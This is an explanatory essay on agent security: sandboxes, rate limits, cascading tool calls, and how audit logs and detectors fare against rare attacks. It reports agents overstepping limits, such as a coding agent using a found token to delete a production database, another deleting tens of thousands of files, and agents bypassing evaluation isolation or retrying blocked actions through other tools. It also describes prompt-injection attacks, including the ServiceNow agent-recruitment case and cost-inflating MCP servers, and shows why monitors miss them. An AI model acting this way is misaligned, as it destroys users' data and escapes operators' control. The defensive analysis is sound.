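Checks on network addresses can stop a server from reaching places it should never contact. Mohiuddin found, for example, that a web request in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases could follow a redirect to an internal address without a proper check. Google fixed the flaw, which was scored 8 out of 10 for severity, by listing permitted address ranges and blocking unsafe ones. The server had no legitimate reason to visit those internal addresses, so Google could block them without having to judge each request.

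All of this assumes that the boundary holds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents bypassed the isolation around internal evaluations and compromised systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI. The paper therefore recommends treating the model as a possible attacker of the sandbox as well as a possible victim of injected text. It also says that a sandbox decides whether an agent may obtain data, but a different control has to govern where the data goes afterward.

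## Why rate limits miss cascades and single harmful calls

A firewall restricts which services an agent can reach but not how much it does there, which rate limiting usually controls. Errico and colleagues claim that rate limiting may fail when a single request triggers cascading actions across several services. One permitted call may also be enough to delete a database or disclose a confidential record, a simpler problem that their claim doesn't cover.

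### How a token bucket counts requests

Many rate limiters use a token bucket. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens, which are permits unrelated to the tokens that a language model reads. Each request uses one token. New tokens arrive at a steady rate *r* until the bucket is full. If a request arrives when the bucket is empty, the limiter refuses or delays it. A caller starts with at most *b* tokens and gains at most *rt* more in time *t*, so it can make at most *b* + *rt* requests in that time.

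Suppose a service gives each caller a bucket of 60 tokens that refills at one per second. A caller with a full bucket can make 120 requests in the first minute, using the 60 stored tokens and the 60 added during that minute, although the service may describe its limit as 60 a minute. With a bucket of 10 tokens, the maximum falls to 70.

This guarantee is exact, but it applies only to what the limiter counts. The operator chooses whether to count calls, text processed, records returned or money spent, and whose requests to count together. Five agents with separate credentials get five buckets, so together they can make five times as many requests as one. If they all use one employee's credential, they share a bucket, and a busy agent can lock the employee out. A limiter at the database counts only calls to the database, not the same agent's activity elsewhere.

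### How one request becomes hundreds of actions

A request's fan-out is the number of further actions it sets off. Suppose a user's request leads to three actions, each of those leads to three more, and this continues for four levels. The levels contain 3, 9, 27 and 81 actions, which makes 121 with the original request. A rate limiter that counts only user requests records one request.

Counting calls at each service doesn't necessarily catch a cascade. If eight services each allow 60 calls a minute, an agent can make 50 calls a minute to each of them, or 400 in total, without reaching any limit. Rate limits miss a cascade in this way only if one request causes many calls, the calls go to separate counters, and nothing adds the counters up.

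Fan-out varies from one action to the next, so an average is more useful than a fixed number. If each action causes *m* others on average, and *m* is below 1, the expected total is 1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1/(1 − *m*) actions per request. That is 2 actions when *m* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 20 when it is 0.95. An attacker whose text raises *m* only slightly, from 0.9 to 0.95, therefore doubles the agent's average workload.

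The formula no longer applies when *m* reaches 1. Each level is then, on average, as large as the one before, and the expected total has no upper limit. Many cascades will still end early by chance. When *m* is above 1, the levels grow on average, and some cascades will continue until a limit, an error or a person stops them. In the tree of 121 actions, *m* was 3, and the total stayed finite only because the example ended after four levels.

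The NSA warns about several ways to overload MCP servers, including "prompt storms" and recursive task requests, in which one task generates another. It adds that such attacks are not unique to agents that use MCP. The agency doesn't report how common they are.

### An experiment with costly tool calls

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much a malicious MCP server can add to the cost of one request. Their server offered a tool under its usual name and eventually returned the usual answer, but first it led the agent through several extra calls to the same tool and made it write a long piece of text for each one. An automated search adjusted the server's wording to maximize the cost while still letting the agent finish the user's task.

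The researchers tried this on six models with 464 queries from two collections of tool-use tasks, ToolBench and BFCL. Each query needed only one tool. These are the results for ToolBench, where length means the average number of tokens the model wrote per query:

| Model | Ordinary length | Length under attack | Increase | Tasks completed normally | Tasks both inflated and completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
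| Llama-3.3-70B | 260 | 81,830 | 315× | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Mistral Large | 127 | 61,354 | 483× | 90.8% | 81.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 | 65,546 | 333× | 86.6% | 78.9% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 638 | 65,273 | 102× | 94.6% | 80.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 | 63,694 | 100× | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Seed-32B | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66× | 90.4% | 84.3% |

The largest increase was 658-fold, for Mistral Large on BFCL. Energy use rose roughly 100- to 560-fold. An ordinary workload on the same hardware slowed by about half on average, which other users would have noticed.

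A limit on the number of calls would probably not have stopped this. Zhou and colleagues gave a competing attack six tool calls per query to match their own. At six calls, the agent wrote roughly 10,000 to 14,000 tokens per call, so most of the tokens came from the length of each call. The malicious server also can't be trusted to limit itself, so the host or a gateway would have to count the calls.

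Monitoring the content didn't work either. The researchers asked models to check their own behaviour and had two safety classifiers read the full record of each task. These monitors flagged the attack less than 3% of the time. The classifiers look for unsafe content, and the attack used long but harmless tool arguments. Users also got a correct answer in most cases, so checking the answer would have revealed little.

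Zhou and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 in a simulator with prepared tool responses. They acknowledge that results may differ in production systems and on longer tasks with several tools. The attack shows that one request can become hundreds of times more expensive, but it ran through a single server, so it doesn't test the cascade across several services that Errico and colleagues describe.

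### One ServiceNow agent recruits another

A request can also spread from one agent to others. ServiceNow sells companies software for running help desks and other internal services. Its Now Assist product includes agents that can send one another requests for help. AppOmni, which sells security tools for such platforms, describes how its researcher Aaron Costello used this feature to copy a confidential ticket.

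Costello created a user who could open tickets but not read other people's, and used it to open a ticket with malicious instructions in its description. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. That agent's job was to read and summarise tickets, but the instructions led it to recruit a second agent that could read and change records. The contents of a restricted ticket ended up in Costello's own ticket, where he could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

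A component called the Orchestrator, not the administrator, chose the second agent. It searches for an agent suited to each task and can find one if the language model supports the feature, the agents belong to the same team, and the agent is marked as discoverable. All three conditions held by default. The agents also ran with the administrator's permissions, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to send data out by email.

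AppOmni, the vendor that ran this demonstration, has a product to sell and doesn't give a success rate. The demonstration confirms that one request can lead agents to take actions nobody asked for. Copying the ticket took only one read and one update beyond the ordinary work, so the demonstration doesn't show a flood of calls, and a separate rate limit for each agent would have made little difference.

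ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended. According to The Hacker News (2025), the company then updated its documentation to describe the risks more clearly. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that the company also emailed customers about the risks but left the feature on by default.

ServiceNow has a reasonable case. Several specialised agents are easier to build than one that does everything, and they're of little use together if they can't pass work on. But the people who benefit from the default may not know about it, and AppOmni says even administrators often don't know that the components behind it exist. Costello would prefer customers to switch the feature on themselves. His article also recommends dividing agents into small teams, which limits how far a request can spread, and keeping powerful tools in supervised mode, where a person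 reviews each action.

### One call deletes a production database

A rate limit of *N* calls caps the total damage at *N* times the worst that a single call can do. If one call can delete everything, even a limit of one call allows that to happen.

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing, when it ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix it on its own. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds. Rental companies lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for customers who had arrived to collect a car. The outage lasted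 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, in which Abdelwahab confirms that the deletion took a single authenticated request. The agent had found an access token on the user's computer, and the token covered everything in the customer's account. Railway's API accepted the request just as it would have accepted one from a deployment script.

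The single call also started a cascade. Railway's system deleted the storage volume and then the records of the volume's backups, so PocketOS could no longer see the backups. A rate limiter that counted the agent's requests would have recorded only one, however many deletions followed inside Railway.

Abdelwahab writes that Railway has restored all the data PocketOS lost, and Tom's Hardware also reports a recovery. Railway had kept separate copies in case of a disaster. Techzine says PocketOS could not fully recover several months of data, but that report is probably out of date.

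Nobody attacked PocketOS. Errico and colleagues list this kind of failure among their threats as "the helpful agent as inadvertent adversary". Such an agent makes well-formed calls and follows its policies, but causes harm while trying to finish its task. They distinguish this from misconfiguration, where someone gives the agent more access than intended. PocketOS seems to have suffered from both, because the token gave far more access than the work required. An attacker whose instructions reached the same agent could presumably have caused the same deletion with the same call.

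A less well-documented case shows that a single operation can delete thousands of files. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) retells a developer's account from Reddit. The developer asked Claude Code to make eleven repairs, and the first ten went well. The last was to clear and rebuild a test folder. The folder contained 614 links to the developer's real files, and the clean-up followed them. It deleted about 55,550 files in 103 seconds, when it should have deleted only about 7,300. The operation also damaged the project's Git history, which the developer might otherwise have used to restore the files.

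Deletion seems to be a common form of damage by AI agents. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera collected public reports of incidents with agents. РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report on the research, gives a total of 7,246 reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies. Cyera recorded actual damage in 137 of those 344, and 65 of the 137 involved deleted data. Dramatic deletions are more likely to become public than small ones, so these figures don't show how often agents delete things by mistake.

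### A budget for the whole request

The obvious way to limit a cascade is to count every call that one user request causes. The system gives the request an identifier and a limit, such as 100 calls. Every later call carries the identifier and counts toward the same limit, whichever agent makes it and whichever service receives it. In the example with eight services, the agent would have to stop after 100 calls instead of making 400.

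This only works if the shared identifier is passed on at every handover, including when one agent asks another for help. The `id` in an MCP message won't work for this because it only matches one reply to one call. The shared identifier is easy to lose when the connection is indirect. For example, if an agent writes a ticket that later triggers a second agent, the second agent's work will look like a new request with a fresh budget unless the ticket system is designed to pass the identifier on. A gateway can count actions, except those that a service carries out internally, such as Railway's deletion of the backup records.

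The system also has to reduce the budget before a call goes ahead. Otherwise ten agents working in parallel could each find one action left and all use it.

Zhou and colleagues tested their attack against two budgets, a cap on tokens per session and a limit on tool calls. Both limited the cost, but the attack still worked on most models by using as much of the budget as it could. They conclude that budgets throttle the abuse but don't detect or prevent it.

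The result favours token budgets more than it first appears to. Llama-3.3 normally wrote 260 tokens per ToolBench query and wrote 81,830 under attack. If an operator capped it at 2,600 tokens, the attacker could raise usage to only 10 times the normal level instead of 315 times. An operator who mainly worries about the bill would consider that a success, even though the attack still works. The cap would not prevent the theft of a record, because stealing one uses very little of the budget.

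Other limits can supplement the total:

- A depth limit stops a chain of actions after a fixed number of levels. It prevents endless recursion, and with three new actions per level, a limit of two levels reduces the total from 121 to 13. However, one action that directly causes 120 others has a depth of only one.
- A spending limit counts money or model tokens, so it would catch the long calls in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. The request that deleted the PocketOS database would have cost almost nothing.
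- A circuit breaker stops all calls to a service after too many errors or slow replies, then lets a few through to see whether the service has recovered. This prevents an agent from repeatedly calling a service that is already failing. It doesn't react when every call succeeds, as the deletion did, and an attacker may be able to trip it on purpose to cut other users off.

Stopping a task partway through can also cause problems. Suppose an agent is moving 5,000 customer records and its budget runs out after 3,000. The company now has its records in two places, and if someone restarts the task, the agent may repeat steps it has already completed. The NSA notes that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency, the property that repeating an operation has no further effect. A repeated payment, for example, could charge the customer twice.

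The agent may also try to work around the limit. Errico and colleagues warn that agents retry blocked operations in other ways. If one tool reaches its limit, the agent may do the same thing with another tool that has its own count. A shared budget across all tools avoids this, which is another reason to count calls at a gateway.

### Weighting calls by their effect

Because some calls do much more harm than others, an operator could count them more heavily toward the limit. A read might count as 1 point, a change as 5 and a deletion as 50, with a limit of 60 points per request. An agent could then read 60 records but delete only one.

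A single deletion can still destroy a database. Raising the weight of a deletion to 100 points would prevent that, but it would also block every legitimate deletion. To let an agent delete a test volume but not the production one, the weight has to depend on the call's target. Abdelwahab points out that an interface can treat production and staging the same even though a person knows the difference. In the PocketOS case, the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so the system setting the weight would have needed information about what that volume was for.

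Limiting the number of items affected is more promising when there are many of them. A cap of 10,000 deleted files would have allowed the 7,300 intended deletions in the Claude Code case and saved at least 38,000 of the 48,218 files that the agent deleted by mistake. The component that carries out the deletion has to enforce the cap, because a limiter that counts tool calls can't measure how many files a clean-up will remove. Somebody also has to choose a suitable cap in advance.

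After the incident, Railway delayed deletions instead of limiting the number of calls. Its website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted data at once. Railway extended the same delay to the API, so a single call can still start a deletion but can't complete it immediately. A delay can't undo a disclosure, though, once an outsider has read the data. Preventing disclosure requires rules about who may see the data, and the riskiest actions may need a person's approval.

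### Why the threshold is hard to set

The NSA describes attackers who exhaust a server with legitimate but overly complex tasks, and warns that these attacks can be difficult to distinguish from valid high load. A finance team closing its month-end accounts may also send a sudden surge of long, demanding requests, and a rate limiter detects only the surge, not the reason for it.

Token use varies widely even on ordinary tasks. With no attack, Mistral Large generated an average of 87 tokens per query and Seed-32B generated 950 on the same BFCL queries. A cap at ten times Mistral's average would cut off many ordinary tasks if the company switched to Seed. These queries were simple and used a single tool, so token use probably varies more in real office work.

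Suppose that each action in a company's harmless tasks causes 0.9 others on average, and that the number follows a Poisson distribution. The average task then has 10 actions, though about 41% of tasks have only one. If the company stopped every task at 100 actions, ten times the average, it would interrupt about 1.7% of harmless tasks. These would probably be the long jobs that people most wanted to hand over. The ServiceNow demonstration would have stayed far below the same limit.

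Limits based on human behaviour also fit agents poorly. Abdelwahab says that agents on Railway's platform work faster and take more turns than people do. An operator who raises the limits for them also lets an attacker make more calls. The developer who lost 48,218 files had just watched the agent complete ten repairs correctly, and any limit high enough for those repairs would probably have allowed the eleventh.

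Separate thresholds for each kind of task would help. A company could allow 20 actions for categorising a ticket and 5,000 for moving a database, so that a ticket could never start a job that large. This depends on identifying the task correctly at the start, before the agent has read any untrusted content. It also takes some work to maintain, because each new kind of task needs its own limit.

### Where volume still matters to an attacker

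Rate limits work best against harm that requires many requests. An agent that keeps repeating the same call will soon reach its limit, whether or not anyone intended the loop. Limits also stop one user's agents from taking all the capacity of a shared service, although Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the operator should count the text processed as well as the calls.

Rate limits can also slow down an attacker who needs several attempts. If an injection takes 500 attempts on average, a limit of five tickets a day for each customer account means those attempts would take 100 days from one account. Someone with 100 accounts could make them in a day, so the limit's effectiveness depends on the company's checks on new accounts.

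Rate limits help most clearly against bulk theft, but only if each call can return just a little data. Suppose a company has 100,000 customers and its agent can look up one customer per call. At a limit of 60 calls a minute, copying the whole list would take almost 28 hours, which gives the company time to notice. If the agent can write its own database queries, a single call could return the whole list, and the limit would offer no protection. Even when each call returns only one customer, an attacker who wants a single customer's record can get it with the first call.

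## Why logs may not separate an attack from ordinary use

A theft that is too small for a rate limit to stop should still appear in the audit log, where somebody could find it later. Errico and colleagues claim that logging may fail to detect attacks that resemble legitimate use. A log can also miss an event or record it under an identity that several people or programs share, but better engineering can fix both problems. A harder problem is an entry that is complete and accurate but doesn't show whose instruction caused the action.

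### Events missing from the log

The NSA attributes poor MCP logging to the specification, which gives basic guidance and leaves developers to decide what to record. The agency thinks logs should let investigators follow a sequence of actions across sessions and help detect malformed requests and authorisation failures.

Audit logs in products from large vendors have had gaps too. When Microsoft 365 Copilot summarises a company file, the audit log should show that Copilot opened the file on a named user's behalf. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* describes how Pistachio, a security training company, found in July 2025 that Copilot sometimes read a file without leaving this entry. Pistachio noticed the missing entries by chance while testing a product that relies on them, which suggests that ordinary users had caused the same gap by accident.

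According to Pistachio, another researcher had disclosed the problem a year earlier, and heise online's *AI assistant* also reports that Microsoft had known about it for months. Microsoft fixed it in August 2025. It issued no CVE, because customers had nothing to install, and told Pistachio that it didn't plan to announce the flaw. The published accounts don't mention anyone recovering the missing entries. An organisation that searches its log for that period may therefore wrongly conclude that nobody used Copilot to read a particular file.

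Vendors may also add logging to a new agent later than to their older products. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces that an interface companies already used to audit Claude chats now also covers two of its agents, which Anthropic says "closes a gap". The beta still leaves out Claude Code on the web and sessions run through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services, although companies can collect some activity data by other means.

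Even a log of every tool call may omit what happened between calls. In 2025, IBM researchers ran penetration tests (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) on two proprietary agent products. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report that developers didn't always log an agent's internal steps, such as its reasoning and observations. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring framework for systems with several agents, keeps a fuller log. It records when each agent starts and finishes, every model call and tool use, and details such as token counts and the meaning of the text.

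### Actions under a shared or borrowed identity

Some companies give all employees the same access token for an MCP server. Errico and colleagues point out that the log then records every action under one identity, so an investigator can't tell which employee's agent was responsible. Replacing a stolen token is also difficult because the company has to update every user's settings. The NSA notes that MCP itself doesn't define how to associate a session with an identity and leaves the choice to developers.

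Giving each employee a separate login solves the problem of the shared token, but an agent that uses an employee's login still appears in the log under that employee's name, as the reviewer's agent presumably did in the Azure DevOps case. Recording both the user and the agent is better. Microsoft's log does this when it works, because it uses one type of entry when Copilot accesses a file and another when a user opens the file directly.

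An agent's malicious activity can also escape notice because a company trusts its own servers. In the IBM tests, existing monitoring systems did not flag the attack, because it came from trusted internal services. The researchers had gained remote control of a server, which is not ordinary use, so a monitor that examined the agent's behaviour might have caught it. The result shows that companies can't rely on monitoring designed for older applications, but it doesn't show that the attack was indistinguishable from normal work.

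### Correct entries that don't show the cause

Suppose an analyst's agent exports a customer list to a shared folder every Monday. One Monday, a malicious support ticket triggers the export without anyone asking for it, and the attacker has access to the folder. If the log records only the user, time, tool and parameters, the entry is accurate but looks the same as in any other week, because the log doesn't record that the instruction came from a ticket.

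Most attacks resemble a routine task less closely, but they often take place in the middle of one. *AgentTracer* (2026) represents the calls a user's request needs as *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, and the calls an injection adds as *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. Because the agent keeps working on the user's task, the log may list the calls in the order *u*₁, *a*₁, *u*₂, *a*₂, without labelling which kind each one is. The paper proposes grouping the calls by the goal each one serves, so that an investigator who finds one suspicious call can trace the others. The investigator still needs a reason to suspect the first call.

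### A limit on every detector

A detector reads each session's record and decides whether to raise an alert. If an attack and an ordinary session leave identical records, the detector has to treat them the same way, so it can catch attacks without raising false alarms only to the extent that attacks leave different records from ordinary sessions. Total variation distance measures this difference. It is 0 if attacks and ordinary sessions produce every kind of record equally often, and 1 if they have no kind of record in common.

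Let *P*(*x*) be the share of attacks that leave record *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the share of ordinary sessions that do. If a detector flags a set of records *A*, its true-positive rate is *P*(*A*) and its false-positive rate is *Q*(*A*). The difference between them has an upper limit:

*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*) ≤ ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

The right-hand side is the total variation distance. A detector reaches the limit by flagging exactly the records that are more common in attacks than in ordinary work. Flagging any other record raises the false alarm rate at least as much as the detection rate.

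Here is an invented example for an agent that handles customer data:

| What the record shows | Ordinary sessions | Attacks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up single customers | 90% | 20% | 70 points |
| Exports the list to a known folder | 9% | 50% | 41 points |
| Exports the list to a new address | 1% | 30% | 29 points |

The differences add up to 140 points, and half of that is 70. A detector that flags both kinds of export catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary sessions, a gap of 70 points. No detector using only these records can achieve a larger gap, even if it is a much more capable language model.

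The limit supports Errico and colleagues' claim, but only for a particular log. Attacks that look like ordinary use in a list of tool names may look very different once the log includes the amount of data or the user's request. Adding a field can't lower the limit, because a detector can ignore the field.

### Why rare attacks make most alerts false

When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of ordinary sessions, and 1 session in 10,000 is an attack. In a million sessions there are 100 attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 ordinary sessions, or 9,999. Only 99 of its 10,098 alerts are correct, about 1%.

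Most alerts in this example are false because attacks are rare among the events the detector examines. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%, roughly the base rate (the share of events that are attacks). Stefan Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection in 2000.

Base rates can also change which detector is preferable. In the table above, flagging only exports to a new address gives a gap of 29 points, compared with 70 for flagging both kinds of export. But at one attack in 10,000 sessions, about 0.3% of the narrower rule's alerts would be correct, compared with 0.08% of the broader rule's. The narrower rule misses more attacks, but an analyst who can check only a few alerts would find more attacks with it.

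An alert that is right 1% of the time still has some value. An analyst who reads all 10,098 flagged sessions finds 99 of the 100 attacks without reading the other 990,000 or so, but at ten minutes per session this takes almost 1,700 hours. If a second check had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, applying it to only the flagged sessions would leave about 98 attacks and 100 false alarms. But two models that read the same log entries will probably misjudge many of the same sessions.

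### How common injection attempts are

The figure of one attack in 10,000 is only an illustration. The best evidence on real attempts comes from the public web. In April 2026, Google reported on a search for known injection patterns in Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages each. Google searched for typical phrases, had its Gemini model judge the purpose of each suspicious text, and then had people review the results.

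Most pages that matched Google's simple search were harmless, and many of these were research papers or articles about prompt injection. Google therefore had the same problem as a detector of rare attacks, and added further checks to deal with it. Many of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests for AI agents to stay away. A small number were meant to steal data, and some were meant to delete files.

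The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google saw few signs that attackers were using the advanced techniques researchers had published in 2025. Its post doesn't give the number of malicious pages it found, so nobody can calculate a rate. The archive also omits most social media, and the search could have missed unusual wording.

Other reports suggest that some attackers are serious. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes a study in which the security company Forcepoint found injections that attempted payment fraud. The same templates appeared on several sites, which Forcepoint takes as a sign of organised tools. But neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

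The security company Zscaler found two live websites that targeted AI agents, one of which tried to make them pay a small cryptocurrency fee. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, 4 of the 26 models Zscaler tested in a sandbox made a payment. The attacker's real account had received some money, but never the exact fee, so there was no sign that the site had fooled an agent outside the sandbox.

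Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP on 16 underground forums rose by 67% between February and August 2026. The increase shows growing interest among criminals but doesn't measure how many attacks took place.

A company can't work out from these figures how many of its own sessions attackers have hijacked, because that depends on how often its agents read injected text and how often the injections work. If 1 session in 1,000 contained an injection and 2% of injections succeeded, 1 session in 50,000 would be a successful attack. Only about 0.2% of the alerts from the detector in the earlier example would then be correct. A model that resists injection better makes successful attacks rarer, which makes the company safer but increases the proportion of false alerts. Because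 successful attacks are so rare, it can be worth flagging failed attempts as well.

### Tests of detectors on agent records

Researchers have built many detectors that look for attacks in records of agents' tool calls, and several do well in tests. *TraceAegis* (2025) learns rules from normal records and flags sessions that break them. Its benchmark contains thousands of normal and abnormal behaviours in healthcare and company purchasing. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites an F1 score above 0.94 for TraceAegis, where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms, but says the method needs labelled templates for each scenario. Another detector in the same comparison, trained on 35,000 synthetic records, raised false alarms on 66.7% of harmless data.

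A detector with a good F1 score can still do poorly when attacks are rare, because the score depends on the share of attacks in the test set. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations, including the one for TraceAegis. In test sets that mixed attacks with harmless sessions, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total. None of the evaluations varied that share to measure how the detector would perform if attacks were rarer.

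Abbasi and colleagues tested their own detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions covering email, banking, the web, coding and medicine. One detector, based on which tools the agent called and how it behaved, had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless session about 88% of the time. But when attacks made up 2% of sessions, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct.

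They also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. When AlignmentCheck ran on an open Llama model with sessions from AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks, 9.6% of its alerts would be correct at a 2% attack rate.

The next table extends these results to rarer attacks. It also includes *DriftNet* (2026), a detector that missed 12 attacks and raised 14 false alarms in 1,722 test sessions. Abbasi and colleagues put the share of attacks in its test at 45%, which implies a detection rate of about 98.5% and a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%. The last column assumes that each detector's error rates stay the same.

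| Detector | False alerts per correct alert, 2% of sessions attacked | False alerts per correct alert, 1 in 10,000 attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Example with 99% detection and 1% false alarms | 0.5 | 100 |
| DriftNet | 0.7 | 150 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama | 9.4 | 1,900 |
| Abbasi and colleagues' tool and behaviour detector | 12.2 | 2,500 |

The detectors were tested on different sessions, so the table isn't a fair ranking. Still, even DriftNet, with only 26 errors, would produce mostly false alerts if attacks were as rare as in the example.

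In 11 of the 12 attacks that DriftNet missed, one or two bad steps were hidden in an otherwise normal session. In 9 of the 12, the text labelled as the source of the injection contained no readable malicious instruction and looked like a routine tool result, which may partly reflect how the benchmark's data was generated or labelled. Still, DriftNet had the most trouble with the kind of attack that Errico and colleagues describe, although it caught the great majority of attacks overall.

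Harmless sessions can also resemble attacks. AgentDrift contains 1,500 "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. With attacks held at 2% of sessions, between 3.9% and 11.7% of the alerts from Abbasi and colleagues' detector were correct, depending on what share of the harmless sessions were hard negatives. A company whose normal work often looks suspicious should therefore expect more false alerts than benchmark results indicate.

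A detector that works at one company may also fail at another. Detectors trained on AgentDrift, including one that copied DriftNet's design, all performed at about chance level on AgentDojo, with AUROC scores between 0.47 and 0.52 (0.5 is chance). They had apparently learned features of the synthetic data, such as recurring templates, instead of general signs of an attack. The ranking of detectors also reversed when fewer than about half of the tool calls in a test used tools the detectors had seen in training. Companies that connect agents to many services could face this problem because they regularly add new tools.

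AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark, transferred much better, with an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. This may be because it compares each action with the user's request, which remains informative when the tools change. But it also uses a large language model, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from seeing the request. The attackers in this study did not adapt to the detectors, and only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined tested attackers who did.

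### What a provenance log adds

Provenance is the record of where a piece of text or data came from. As well as the user's prompt and the full response, the log entry that Errico and colleagues recommend includes the agent's reasoning, where available, and a list of the data sources it used. An entry based on their proposal might look like this:

```json
{
  "user": "analyst-17",
  "time": "2026-09-14T10:32:08Z",
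  "session": "s-4821",
  "user_prompt": "Summarise today's support tickets",
  "server": "warehouse",
  "tool": "export_customers",
  "parameters": { "region": "all" },
  "response": "[redacted: 5,210 email addresses]",
  "data_sources": ["support/ticket-903", "warehouse/customers"]
}
```

The tool name and parameters could belong to the analyst's usual export. But the request was to summarise tickets, which doesn't require a customer list. The agent had also read ticket 903, which an investigator can open and check for an instruction.

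This can also make detection easier. In the invented example, suppose the log shows whether the agent read text from outside the company before exporting the list to a known folder, and that it did so in every attack of this kind but in only a tenth of ordinary exports. A detector that flags exports to a known folder after such reading, along with all exports to a new address, still catches 80% of attacks, but its false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 1.9%. The limit on the gap between these rates rises from 70 points to 78.1.

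The extra field is less informative if ordinary work often begins with outsiders' text. It would be much less informative for a support agent, which reads tickets before almost everything it does. Errico and colleagues' list of data sources shows what the agent read, but not which text caused a particular call. The agent's reasoning may help identify the cause, but it is model-generated text and may be wrong.

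Logging prompts and responses takes more space than logging only the names of tools. If 1,000 employees' agents each make 200 tool calls a day and each entry takes half a kilobyte, the log grows by 100 megabytes a day. If each entry also contains 10 kilobytes of prompts and responses, the log grows by about 2.1 gigabytes a day, or roughly 770 gigabytes a year. Most companies could afford to store that much, but making it quick to search costs more, and agents that retrieve large files would produce far more data. Errico and colleagues recommend keeping recent entries in fast storage, archiving older ones, and keeping summaries rather than a permanent record of every minor event.

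The NSA suggests storing a hash of each result where feasible. A hash takes up very little space and can confirm that a saved copy of a document is the one the agent received, but it can't recover the original text if somebody has since edited or deleted the document. Keeping the full text of tickets, emails and other content that outsiders can write therefore seems sensible, since an attacker may later remove an instruction they planted there.

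The loss of privacy is probably the greater drawback. A complete log collects customers' personal details, employees' requests and any passwords the agent reads, often from systems the company had kept apart. Errico and colleagues advise replacing sensitive details with a note of their type, their location and how the system detected them. In the example, an investigator could then see that the response contained 5,210 email addresses but not whose they were, which the company may need to know to warn its customers.

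Restricting access to the contents is another option. Anthropic's audit-log export for organisations covers the past 180 days and includes the identifiers of chats and projects, but not their titles or contents. A smaller group of administrators can export the contents separately. This protects employees' privacy, but someone with only the audit log can't see an injected instruction.

An attacker may also try to change the log. Errico and colleagues recommend chaining entries by storing in each one a hash of the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An attacker who controls the log could recalculate the whole chain, so the company should keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere. These measures make tampering visible, but they can't reveal an event that the system never recorded, as happened with Copilot.

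### How logs help after an attack and during failed attempts

The statistical argument is weakest after a company learns of an attack from another source. At that point, a log that was nearly useless for detecting the attack can be very useful for investigating it. Suppose a confidential record appears in public and the log shows that 50 sessions had read it. If one of them was the attack, the base rate is 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 10,000. About two-thirds of alerts would then be correct for the detector that catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of ordinary sessions. An analyst could also read all 50 sessions.

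Combining logs from several services can provide the first clue to an attack. Errico and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends data to an outside address moments after the same address appeared in a malicious ticket. Either event could look harmless alone, but the combined logs could show the connection. This works only if the logs include the text of the ticket and the destination of the data.

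Failed tool calls may give an earlier warning, which is why David C advises watching for them. For example, an agent that handles tickets might try several times to open a payroll database it cannot access. These refusals stand out because the agent has no reason to use that database, whereas the calls that later send out stolen data may look ordinary.

Agents also often make harmless errors, such as entering a date in the wrong format and then trying again, so an alert for every error would bring back the base-rate problem. Repeated refusals from a service unrelated to the user's request are better evidence of an attack, and they are more likely if the agent has few permissions. In the Azure DevOps demonstration, the agent had permission to make every reported call, so there may have been no refusals.

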